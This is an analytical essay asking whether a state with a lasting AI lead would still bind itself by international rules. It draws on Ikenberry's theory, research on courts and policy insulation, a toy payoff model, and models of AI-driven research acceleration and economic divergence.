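# Would a state with a permanent AI lead still have reason to bind itself by rules?

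## What is self-binding, and why would the strongest state want it?

A strong state binds itself when it accepts rules or institutions that limit its future use of power and are hard to leave. It can do this through an alliance with a joint command and troops stationed abroad, or through a trade agreement with a procedure for settling disputes. Self-binding differs from restraint, which is only not using the power one has. Other governments know that a state can drop restraint at will.

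Weak states want rules that protect them from stronger neighbours, but it is less obvious why the strongest state would want rules, since it can usually get its way without them. Part of an influential explanation by G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton University, is that dominance fades, and rules a state writes at its peak can go on protecting it afterwards. But a state whose lead in artificial intelligence (AI) lasted indefinitely might never need that protection. An AI lead is the gap in AI capability, and in the power drawn from it, between the leading state and the next.

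### The windfall and the bargain

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed great wars, chiefly those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A major war destroys the old rules and leaves one state, or a few, much stronger than the rest. Ikenberry calls this sudden gain a "windfall" of power and says the winner has three choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win each later dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the other states, leaving them to their quarrels. Or it can institutionalise, turning its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states are willing to join.

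The third choice is a bargain. The leader forgoes some of the immediate gains it could make by pressing its advantage, and agrees to act within common rules and stay engaged with its partners. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership and tie their policies to the order it has designed, instead of resisting it or forming a coalition against it. The leader gains lock-in, which means it fixes favourable rules now so that they outlast the power that produced them.

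Both the leading state and weaker states dislike the alternatives to self-binding, which are domination and abandonment. Weaker states fear being dominated, but losing their protector can be just as dangerous to them. If the leader dominates, it has to coerce or bargain with other states case by case, indefinitely, while they look for ways to resist. If it withdraws, it loses the chance to shape regions whose future it cares about.

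Ikenberry acknowledges that if weaker states expect the leader to decline, they might do better to wait and negotiate from a stronger position. He answers in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) that a credible limit on the leader's conduct is worth having immediately, when the gap in power is widest and the danger greatest. The leader may also be willing to accept less now for the sake of later returns, while weaker states may want their gains sooner.

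The trade is not always possible. In the same book, Ikenberry says it depends on four things: how much harm the leader could do to the others, whether it can credibly limit itself, how much it cares what the others do, and whether the others can keep their side of the bargain. The first matters because a promise of self-limitation is valuable to other states when the leader could otherwise dominate them. Ikenberry remarks that few states would give much in return if Chad offered to bind itself. A state that could wreck its neighbours' economies or overrun their territory can get something for such a promise, provided they believe it.

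### What could hold a strong state to its word

The strongest state has difficulty making other states believe its promises, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce them. Other states know that it will later have both the power and a reason to break its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Ikenberry's answer relies on three features of institutions and their member states.

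The first is that institutions become harder to leave over time. Ikenberry calls them "sticky". Once an institution exists, governments and firms arrange their affairs around it, and each arrangement makes it harder to replace. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, described some of the mechanisms in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on lowering tariffs, increased trade, which in turn increased domestic support for trade. The treaty also accustomed governments to a mild form of international adjudication, which helped prepare the way for the stronger World Trade Organization. Institutions can also affect what tools a government has. Jervis attributes Germany's lack of nuclear weapons in large part to the North Atlantic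 Treaty Organization (NATO), which met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. As a result, a later German government would have no nuclear weapons of its own to turn to in a crisis.

The second feature is voice. Ikenberry (2005) argues in *Power and liberal order* that weaker states will accept a dominant partner more readily if they have regular ways to influence what it does. These include standing councils, formal consultation, and informal contacts with the leader's ministries and legislature. A promise to consult constrains the leader less than a promise to follow a specific rule, because the leader still makes the final decision.

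The third is open democratic government. When a government makes policy through public debate, courts and legislative votes, foreigners can see changes coming and lobby against them. Ikenberry thinks democracies can therefore make commitments that autocracies cannot. He argues that the general security guarantee proposed in 1815 failed mainly because the states involved could not bind themselves, and he cites the personal and erratic diplomacy of Tsar Alexander of Russia as the clearest sign of this.

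When self-binding works, an international order becomes somewhat like a constitution. Ikenberry says such orders "limit the returns to power". In a constitutional democracy, a party that loses an election can accept a few years out of office because the winner may not use the victory to rule for good. Weaker states in a well-institutionalised order are supposed to have a similar assurance. This is an ideal type, and Ikenberry says no historical settlement fully matches it.

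The American order after 1945 comes closest. The war had ruined the other great powers of the West, and Ikenberry holds that no state had ever emerged so dominant from such a consequential war. Yet between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. In Western Europe it wanted economic recovery with open markets, a Germany tied to its neighbours, and stable centrist governments able to resist communism, none of which it could easily get by force. European governments wanted assurance that the Americans would neither dominate nor abandon them. Trade is one example of this exchange. Ikenberry cites the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Joanne Gowa, who argue that smaller countries took a risk in opening their markets, and that the United States had to bind itself to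 the GATT to persuade them to do so.

The example is imperfect evidence because the Soviet threat gave the same countries a separate reason to cooperate. Ikenberry accepts that this makes it hard to measure how much institutions contributed during the Cold War. In the 2005 article, he adds that it is not clear a formal Atlantic alliance would have emerged as it did without the Cold War. His case therefore relies on the order's survival after 1991, when the threat had gone.

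### Did the rules constrain the United States?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, doubt that institutions can bind the state that dominates them. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review essay on *After Victory*, Randall Schweller (2001) praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but rejected its central idea that they can. He argued that if an institution is an instrument of the strong state, it can bind the weak but not the strong state itself, and if it is independent of the strong state, it lacks the strength to bind anyone powerful. In his view, the Western order and its institutions lasted because relations among the industrial democracies were already peaceful. These states share goals and values, and they had no reason to fear that the United States would use its power against them.

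Henry Nau, the third participant in the 2002 exchange, drew a related conclusion from Ikenberry's own text. *After Victory* holds that binding institutions appear when disparities of power are extreme and the states are democracies. Nau argued that, if so, power and regime type are the causes and the institutions are largely their product.

Jervis agreed with Schweller that institutions will not stop a great power whose leaders decide that their interests require breaking a rule. But he thought Schweller was looking at the wrong moment, because by then years of cooperation may have changed what the leaders want and which options are available to them. An institution too weak to prevent a war in a crisis might still keep relations good enough that the crisis never happens. Schweller replied that this claim is very difficult to disprove, and proposed a test. If institutions slowly shape preferences,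 states should break the rules less often over the decades, even as the leading state declines. If they break the rules more often as the leading state weakens, its power was what sustained the order.

Ikenberry conceded in 2005 that under the postwar bargain with Western Europe, "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". He thought the bargain still worked, because loose commitments had been enough to anchor Western Europe in an order that served American interests. His *Liberal Leviathan* predicts more generally that a leading state will try to bind others as tightly as it can while staying as free as it can, much as an official in a large bureaucracy wants precise rules for colleagues and discretion for himself. The postwar institutions fit this prediction, since the United States has weighted votes in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, a veto in the United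 Nations Security Council and supreme command of NATO's combined forces.

This defence makes the theory hard to contradict with evidence, because it counts rules that tightly constrain the leader as self-binding and rules that barely constrain it as skilful bargaining. The leader needs only a modest reason to accept light restraints, since it gives up so little, but the weaker states then get less assurance than the word "binding" suggests.

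Ikenberry revised his position after the George W. Bush administration tried to loosen the country's institutional ties. He distinguishes two versions of his original claim. In the strong version, the United States had bound itself to so many institutions that it could no longer leave. In the weak version, a president could try to leave, but would not want to and would suffer for trying. Ikenberry calls the Bush years an "extraordinary puzzle" for his argument and says only that the administration "may well have paid a price". *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) considers the book's arguments in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. By describing events this way, he accepts that a leading state can turn against an order it built.

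That makes the strong version look untenable, but not the weak one. In the weak version, the argument depends less on the institutions and more on the leading state's motives. If a dominant state can leave when it chooses, but leaving has drawbacks, then whether it stays depends on what it gains by staying.

### What the leader gains

*Liberal Leviathan* gives three reasons for a dominant state to bind itself. One is that doing so reduces the effort of enforcement. A hegemon (a state strong enough to organise the system around itself) can win most of its contests with weaker states, but each contest takes time and resources. Partners who have accepted common rules do much of what those rules require without being pressed. The 2005 article makes the same point about bargaining. A government with standing agreements does not have to gather support afresh each time, as Washington had to for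 its occupation of Iraq.

Another reason is legitimacy. Other states are more likely to accept a leader's position if it works through rules that also bind the leader, at least loosely. They then comply partly because they think they should, and the leader faces less resistance. In a review of *After Victory*, the historian Alex Roland picked out Ikenberry's warning to American leaders who chafe at institutions: the restraints are "precisely what has made American power as durable and acceptable" as it is.

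The remaining reason is to conserve power. In a passage of *After Victory* that Nau quotes, the leading state starts the postwar period "sitting on a declining power base". As other states recover and grow, its share of world power will shrink. Rules written at its peak can keep producing outcomes that favour it after its power has declined, if they are hard enough to change. Ikenberry compares this to insurance. Scholars of new democracies have found that ruling parties strengthen the courts when they expect to lose office, because independent judges will protect them once their opponents govern.

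Ikenberry's 2005 list overlaps with these three motives and adds two. The first is economic interdependence, which makes a state's success depend on other states' policies and so makes coordination more valuable to it. The second is an American political tradition that favours the rule of law at home and abroad.

The insurance motive depends on the leading state expecting its power to decline, a condition Ikenberry stated most sharply in that article. He wrote that as American power declines, favourable rules locked in during the years of dominance will make up for part of the loss. The United States would have an incentive to reduce its commitments "[o]nly if American officials think that unipolarity will last forever" (unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state stands far above all others). The article itself shows that "only" is too strong. A few pages earlier, Ikenberry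 observes that a widening gap in power tempts the leader to renegotiate old bargains, because it suffers less than its partners when talks fail. A leader can feel that temptation without believing its lead is permanent. *Liberal Leviathan* makes the more careful claim that an institutionalised order is "less compelling" to leaders who expect their preeminence to last indefinitely, or even to grow.

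Both statements concern what officials believe, which may differ from what is true. The belief would have been hard to hold in 2005. Ikenberry introduced the condition while discussing the rise of China and India, and he treated American decline as something to prepare for. The belief is easier to imagine with AI, because a large enough lead might give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which means it could get its way against all others combined. Some definitions add that the actor can keep this advantage indefinitely. An official who expected such a lasting advantage would fully meet Ikenberry's condition.

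## How much of the argument depends on the lead eroding?

One of Ikenberry's reasons for a state to bind itself is insurance against decline, but that would not persuade an official who expected the lead to last. His other reasons rest on different assumptions, and some could hold even if no rival ever caught up.

| Reason for self-binding | What it assumes | Does the lead have to erode? |
|---|---|---|
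| Insurance against decline | The leader expects to lose its lead, and its rules will outlast it | Yes |
| Saving on enforcement | Coercing other states case by case is costly | No |
| Legitimacy | Other states can resist, or can withhold help the leader wants | No |
| Economic interdependence | The leader's prosperity depends on other states' policies | No |
| A tradition of the rule of law | The people in charge hold to that tradition | No |

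The motives of legitimacy, interdependence and saving on enforcement depend mainly on how large the lead is and what the leader wants from other states, rather than on how long the lead lasts. A state that stayed slightly ahead of its rivals forever might still need their markets, raw materials and military bases, so the permanence of its lead would remove only the motive to insure itself against losing it. A state with an overwhelming lead for just a few years would still have that insurance motive, but in the meantime it could coerce others with little effort, and they might have no useful help to withhold. A decisive strategic advantage that lasted indefinitely would put all of these motives in doubt.

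In his 2005 article, Ikenberry argued that the United States had more reason to signal restraint after the Cold War than during it. Without a Soviet threat, allies needed American protection less and could more easily ask why the United States should make the rules. They could not form a coalition strong enough to balance American power, but they could obstruct American policies, and their elected leaders might win votes by refusing American requests. On this view, a wider gap in power gives the leading state more reason to seek legitimacy. Presumably that stops once the gap is so wide that obstruction no longer hurts the leading state.

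A comparison in the same article suggests that insurance was not the full explanation. After 1945 the United States joined multilateral institutions with Western Europe but dealt with its East Asian allies mostly through bilateral pacts, which left it freer to act. Its prospect of decline was roughly the same in both cases, so expectations about its lead cannot account for the difference. Ikenberry argues that it wanted less from East Asia and was so dominant there that it could get its way without accepting multilateral limits. He also notes that Western Europe had several states of similar size that could join a common pact, while East Asia did not, so the comparison is only suggestive. The comparison is also in slight tension with *After Victory*, which predicts that a greater advantage makes a leader better able to trade limits on its power for institutional agreements.

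### A small model of the insurance motive

How fast a lead must erode before binding rules are worthwhile as insurance depends on the assumptions. A small model with invented payoffs can show how, though it cannot estimate anything about a real state.

Suppose a leading state chooses once, at the start, between dominating and binding itself by rules. While it is ahead, it gets 10 a year if it dominates and 7 if it binds itself. After a rival overtakes it, it gets 6 a year if it bound itself, but only 2 if it dominated, because it has no rules to protect it. Each year the state has a chance *h*, the erosion rate, of losing its lead, and it never regains a lost lead. Its discount factor is 0.95, so it values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff this year.

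Binding therefore costs the state 3 a year while it leads and earns it an extra 4 a year afterwards. The choice depends on how much of the future falls into each period. Let *L* be the expected number of years of leading, with later years counting for less because of the discount factor. The state leads in the first year for certain, in the second with probability 1 − *h*, in the third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Adding up the discounted terms gives:

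*L* = 1 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *h*))

All future years together, discounted in the same way, come to 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. The state can thus expect *L* discounted years in front and 20 − *L* behind, so that:

binding minus dominating = 4(20 − *L*) − 3*L* = 80 − 7*L*

Binding is the better choice when *L* is below about 11.4, which happens when the erosion rate is above about 4% a year. The table gives the result for several erosion rates, and for a much less patient state with a discount factor of 0.8.

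| Erosion rate per year | Average length of the lead | Binding minus dominating, discount factor 0.95 | Binding minus dominating, discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Permanent | −60 | −15 |
| 2% | 50 years | −21.4 | −12.4 |
| 4% | 25 years | +0.5 | −10.2 |
| 10% | 10 years | +31.7 | −5 |
| 20% | 5 years | +50.8 | +0.6 |

The patient state gains about 32 by binding itself if the erosion rate is 10%. If the rate is zero, it loses 60, because it gives up 3 a year for 20 discounted years and never needs the protection it gets in return.

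The 2% row is further evidence that the insurance motive can fail even when a state does not believe its lead is permanent. At that erosion rate, a state will eventually lose its lead, after fifty years on average. Binding still leaves it about 21 worse off, because the rules would help too late to make up for what it gives up first.

Impatience has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff ten years away counts for about 60% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.8, it counts for about 11%, and the weights on all future years add up to only 5, so the difference becomes 20 − 7*L*. Binding is then not worthwhile even at an erosion rate of 10% a year, and the threshold rises to about 19% a year. A government that thinks mostly about the next election might discount this steeply, even if the country would be better off with a longer view.

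For any payoffs of this kind, with discount factor *d*, binding wins when:

*h* > (yearly cost while ahead ÷ yearly gain once behind) × (1 − *d*) / *d*

With the numbers above, this is 3/4 × 0.053, or about 4%. That threshold depends on the invented payoffs. If binding lowered the leader's yearly payoff by only 1, as it might under the loose commitments Ikenberry describes in the Western order, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%. If the rules protected the state only half as well after its decline, raising its yearly payoff from 2 to 4 instead of 6, the threshold would rise to about 8%. These two changes may well occur together, since rules loose enough to take little from one leader may also do little to restrain the next. But if the lead never erodes, insurance gives the state no reason to bind itself under any choice of payoffs, as long as binding lowers its payoff while it leads.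 A state with a permanent lead would need binding to yield at least as much as dominating, which savings on enforcement and legitimacy might make possible.

In the model, the leader also cannot change the erosion rate, which is a serious simplification. Suppose a dominating state could hold its rivals back and reduce the rate to zero, while a self-bound state would face a rate of 10%. Dominating would then be worth 200 in total and binding about 127. The prospect of decline is supposed to persuade the leader to accept rules, but here it would give the leader a reason to suppress its rivals. If domination provoked enough resistance to speed up the leader's decline, the comparison would shift back towards binding.

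### Temporary power and lasting rules

Economists have a broader theory of why groups with temporary power want lasting institutions. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics partly for this work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) credits them with explaining why rulers sometimes choose institutions that harm society as a whole, and why a commitment problem can keep those institutions in place.

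The theory distinguishes de jure political power, which comes from institutions such as the right to vote or a seat in parliament, from de facto power, which comes from other sources such as wealth, weapons or the ability to organize mass protests. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, argue that groups with de facto power today try to change political institutions to gain more de jure power in the future. A standard example is the extension of voting rights. A movement that can threaten revolution this year may be unable to do so next year. The elite could then break a promise to share its wealth, but it would find it harder to take back the vote.

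The movement and the elite in this example have different motives. The movement expects its power to fade, so it wants institutions that will outlast that power. This is the insurance motive, but the movement is using its temporary strength to limit the elite and is not obviously limiting itself. The elite accepts a limit on its own power because fighting the movement would be worse. Acemoglu and colleagues hold that whether a rise in de facto power leads to democracy depends on how costly and difficult repression is for elites. That corresponds to the enforcement motive, which could persist even if nobody expected the elite to decline.

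Ikenberry's theory gives more direct support to the idea that a state would lock in favourable rules than to the idea that it would bind itself. A state that expects to decline has reason to want favourable rules that last, but it would prefer them to limit only other states. In his account, it accepts limits on itself because weaker states will not join otherwise. If it could impose lasting rules without their agreement, even a rapidly eroding lead would give it little reason to bind itself.

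Lasting institutions can also fail to deliver what their founders wanted. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2008) presents a model in which a group that loses de jure power has an incentive to invest in de facto power to compensate. In that model, the investment can partly or fully cancel the effect of the new institutions. For instance, a democracy may survive on paper while its economic policies continue to favour the old elite. For a declining leader, the danger is that a stronger successor leaves the old institutions in place but gets what it wants by other means. In the small model above, that would lower the payoff of 6 towards 2 and raise the erosion rate needed to justify binding.

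### Courts as insurance

Research on courts tests the insurance motive more directly, because a ruling party that lets judges overrule it is limiting itself. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, describes creating and maintaining an independent judiciary as difficult political problems, and the reason a government would accept one is far from obvious.

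J. Mark Ramseyer, a legal scholar, argued in *The Puzzling (In)dependence of Courts* (1994) that politicians leave courts independent if they expect elections to continue and think they may lose some of them. Independent judges protect them, and some of their policies, while they are out of office. A party that expects to keep winning does not need this protection. Ramseyer contrasted the United States, where the parties alternate in power, with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 until the early 1990s and, he argued, kept much closer control over judges. Of the domestic examples, Japan comes closest to a state with a lasting lead.

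Tom Ginsburg applied the idea to constitution-writing in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which compares constitutional courts in Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea. He argued that politicians who are unsure of winning future elections will create stronger courts and make it easier to bring cases before them. A comparison of three countries cannot easily separate the effect of political uncertainty from the effects of their other differences.

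The insurance theory depends on more than competition. According to Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, independent courts survive when political competition is strong enough, judges' rulings are moderate enough, and the parties are both averse to risk and concerned about the future. He reports that a preliminary empirical test supported his main hypotheses. The small model has counterparts to all of his conditions except risk aversion. Competition corresponds to the erosion rate, moderate rulings to rules that require little sacrifice, and concern for the future to the discount factor. A party or state that especially fears the worst outcome will give up more to avoid it than the model's averages suggest, but it still won't give up anything to avoid an outcome it thinks is impossible.

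More recent evidence is less favourable. Boston, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, studied 44 democracies using 936 yearly observations. They measured how independent courts were in practice on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with three measures of political competition:

- Fractionalisation is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties.
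- Contestation combines several indicators of how often elections lead to turnover and how far parties share power.
- Volatility is how much an election changes the party make-up of the legislature. Boston and colleagues treated this as the closest measure of the insurance theory.

Courts were more independent where fractionalisation and contestation were higher. The estimate for fractionalisation was 0.31 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.07 to 0.56), and the interval for contestation was 0.07 to 0.47. The estimate for volatility was slightly below zero.

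Boston and colleagues explain the pattern without insurance. In their model, legislators avoid voting for a controversial reform if it may fail or if they may not be re-elected to enjoy the credit. A divided legislature therefore leaves more decisions to judges and is also less able to punish them for rulings it dislikes. The courts become more independent even though no party decided to protect itself. Earlier research they cite suggests another explanation, in which judges start ruling against a government when they can see it is about to fall.

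The finding on volatility is weak evidence against the insurance theory. It uses only 55 observations from 14 European countries and measures actual shifts in seats, while the theory concerns what politicians expected when they decided how much power to give the courts. A large swing can also give the incoming majority enough strength to curb judges. Boston and colleagues leave open whether their result challenges the theory. The more lasting problem for the theory is that a correlation between political competition and independent courts, which had seemed to support it, could have several other explanations.

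### Which side pays for protection?

Political scientists have studied the related question of when politicians protect their policies from successors. Terry Moe argued that groups in power know they may lose power, so they write detailed mandates for agencies, limit political oversight and give courts a larger role. These measures make an agency less effective, but the group accepts this to make its policy last. His examples included American environmentalists and consumer groups, who were usually out of power and had a brief chance to create agencies they favoured.

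de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, pointed out that such groups were unusually likely to expect defeat. He asked whether their usual opponents, such as big business, would pay the same price when they held power. To find out, he modelled two groups that compete for power repeatedly. Each period, chance puts one of them in charge, and it decides whether to overturn the other's programme. A group gets 1 if only its own programme is in place, 0 if only the other's is, and an amount between 0 and 1 if both are. If one group ever overturns the other's programme, the other retaliates whenever it has the chance.

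Mutual tolerance can last only if both groups value sharing highly enough. The group that usually wins is harder to satisfy because it seldom loses power and so has little to fear from retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.95 between periods, de Figueiredo's conditions imply that two evenly matched groups will tolerate each other if sharing is worth at least 0.525 to each, on a scale where full control is worth 1 and no control is worth 0. If one group wins 90% of the time, sharing has to be worth about 0.91 to it. If it wins 99% of the time, sharing has to be worth about 0.99, almost as much as full control.

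When de Figueiredo let the groups insulate their programmes at some sacrifice, he found that if one side is much more likely to win, only the weaker side will insulate. This narrows Moe's theory considerably, because only a temporary winner has good reason to make that sacrifice for protection. A state with a long AI lead looks more like a habitual winner.

In his model, restraint comes from the prospect of losing power, and uncertainty about when that will happen makes restraint slightly harder to sustain. If the groups take turns in power on a fixed schedule, sharing needs to be worth only about 0.513 to each, slightly less than when chance gives each the same share of time in power. This is because retaliation is more effective when the other side is certain to get its turn soon. He illustrates these theoretical results with the history of American radio regulation and tariff policy.

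### How far does this carry over to states?

Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* that the divide between domestic and international politics "is not absolute". Politics within some countries is ruthless and coercive, while relations among some states are highly consensual. That is a fair reason to use domestic evidence, but differences between the two settings affect how much we can infer from it.

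Power usually changes hands much faster within democracies than between states. A party with an even chance of losing an election every four years has an erosion rate of about 16% a year, four times the threshold in the small model. A state that expects to lead for fifty years has a rate of 2%, half the threshold. Even if the insurance theory explains parties' behaviour well, a leading state might make the opposite choice for the same reasons. But losing a lead could do more damage than losing an election, perhaps including the loss of territory or security, so protection would be more valuable to a state if the rules worked.

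Such rules are less certain to work abroad than at home. De Figueiredo recounts an argument by Moe and Michael Caldwell that insulating policies from reversal suits the United States because several branches of government can block a repeal. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can usually undo its predecessor's policies, so there is less reason to insulate them. International rules are hard to replace for other reasons, such as the habits and investments that build up around them, but a newly dominant state can still ignore a rule or leave an institution.

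Parties also expect to return to power. In the models of Stephenson and de Figueiredo, a government holds back partly because its opponents will eventually be able to treat it as it treated them. A state that has been overtaken may never get the chance to treat the new leader the same way. It would have to rely on the institutions it had built to restrain that leader, and the American record described earlier gives only limited reason to expect that they would.

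## How could AI make a lead permanent?

A state whose lead will never erode has no need to bind itself by rules as insurance against losing that lead. Several writers have proposed ways AI could make a lead this durable, but discussions of their proposals often treat four different claims about a lead as one.

| Claim | What it means | How it can hold without the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | The leader stays ahead for decades | Rivals match each advance after a delay, so the gap lasts but does not widen |
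| Self-reinforcing lead | Being ahead speeds further progress, so the gap widens | The gap starts small, or progress reaches a limit before the leader can overpower anyone |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The leader could get its way against all others combined | The leader does not use the advantage, and rivals catch up |
| Permanent lead | The erosion rate is zero or close to it | |

A permanent lead does not have to be large, either, so it need not allow the leader to coerce anyone.

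In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, simulated two economic blocs competing in advanced AI. The results include examples of the first two claims. In one scenario, the leader kept a sizeable advantage for 20 years, but the gap was not self-reinforcing. In some other runs, the gap was self-reinforcing but grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was, on average, only about 30% higher than the follower's.

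### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could reinforce itself if AI systems did AI research, because better systems would do more research and so produce still better systems. If this compressed years of AI progress into months or less, it would be an intelligence explosion. AI has partly begun to do this research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI did 1% of research and development work by itself in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people overseeing that work only in broad terms.

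Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Each improvement in software lets those computers do the work of more researchers, but the next improvement takes more work to find. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times this automated workforce doubles when the total research done to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and progress speeds up. Progress continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

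In the simplest version, each doubling of the workforce takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 71% as long if *r* = 2 and twice as long if *r* = 0.5.

Now suppose two states follow the same path, with the follower one year behind, and that the first doubling takes a year. The table shows how many times larger the leader's automated workforce is than the follower's.

| Months since the leader automated its research | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
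|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 36 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 11.7 |

The follower stays one year behind. When *r* is 2, the gap in capability still widens, because a year's head start gives a larger advantage as progress gets faster. But if progress stops at some limit, the follower reaches the same limit a year later and the gap closes. Returns above 1 can therefore make a lead self-reinforcing, but they cannot make it permanent unless the leader uses its advantage before the follower catches up.

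Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such claims rest on weak data and misspecified models.

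*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which accelerating progress looks about as likely as not. The model splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Progress accelerates only if the returns to both are above 1. If AI becomes more efficient but some tasks still need people, those tasks slow the rest. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same computing power is divided among more tasks.

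Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty that better data could resolve is about how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

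The most serious objection is that automated researchers would also need computing power for experiments and for training new systems. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs the researchers but leaves out these other needs. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. They think it is unclear whether experiments do. Training runs also take time, and some currently last three months or more.

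Even without these bottlenecks, the acceleration may not last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a possible sequence in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles into a faster but steady exponential, and then slows as the technology approaches its limits. If a follower stayed a fixed time behind the leader, the gap between them would widen, then hold steady, and finally shrink.

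### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead in AI could also become a lead in the whole economy. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work, mental and physical.

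At present, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into more workers. With AGI, it could use that output to build computers and robots to do the work, and then use what they produce to build more. Davidson argues that growth would then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. In Davidson's illustration of superexponential growth, each economy's output follows

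*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is the same constant for everyone. The larger economy grows faster simply because it is larger. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading freely within itself, has 40%. By the time the first bloc's output has grown tenfold, the formula gives it about 86% of the world total. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it has about 98%.

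The rest of the world counts as a single economy in this example because countries that trade with each other share the benefits of growth. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson observes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

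However, no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies that a leader could separate its economy from the rest of the world gradually, or accept a large but brief loss of output. An economy that doubles every year or faster can soon make up that loss. The leader could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its advantage.

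Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to make discoveries, while others can buy its products and take them apart, train their own AI on its systems' outputs, or steal its secrets. Its companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by helping to run production in other countries, where the new robots would then be built. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, because it would mean blocking profitable sales and excluding friendly democracies. A bloc of allies might, however, keep the technology from authoritarian rivals.

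A bloc that outgrew everyone outside it might set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid its regions from breaking away.

Like fast research, superexponential growth does not make a lead permanent. In Davidson's account, a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. He argues that it could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, with no special advantage for the first to arrive, the leader would still hold 90% of it after the others had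 matched its technology.

This is one of the few economic arguments that implies an erosion rate near zero. It depends on the leader reaching those resources before the gap closes and being able to keep what it claims. Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### A threshold for economic divergence

Sytsma's model specifies more exactly when a lead widens. It tracks the gap between a leading bloc and a following one in three main variables: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions also track a gap in other capital. The leader begins with a temporary advantage of 3 to 24 months.

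Once that ends, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the yearly change in the gaps:

change in technology gap = *λx* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap + *λz* × deployment gap

Here *λx* and *λz* describe how each gap changes by itself. Each is negative if its gap tends to close, for instance because followers copy the leader. The other two numbers measure feedback. Using AI more widely generates experience that improves it (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*).

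The gaps widen if *λx* + *λz* is positive, as it can be in an intelligence explosion. They also widen if *βρ* is greater than *λxλz*, even when both gaps would close by themselves. For example, if each gap would otherwise shrink at a rate of 20% a year, *λxλz* is 0.04. Feedback strengths of 0.25 each make *βρ* about 0.06, so the lead grows.

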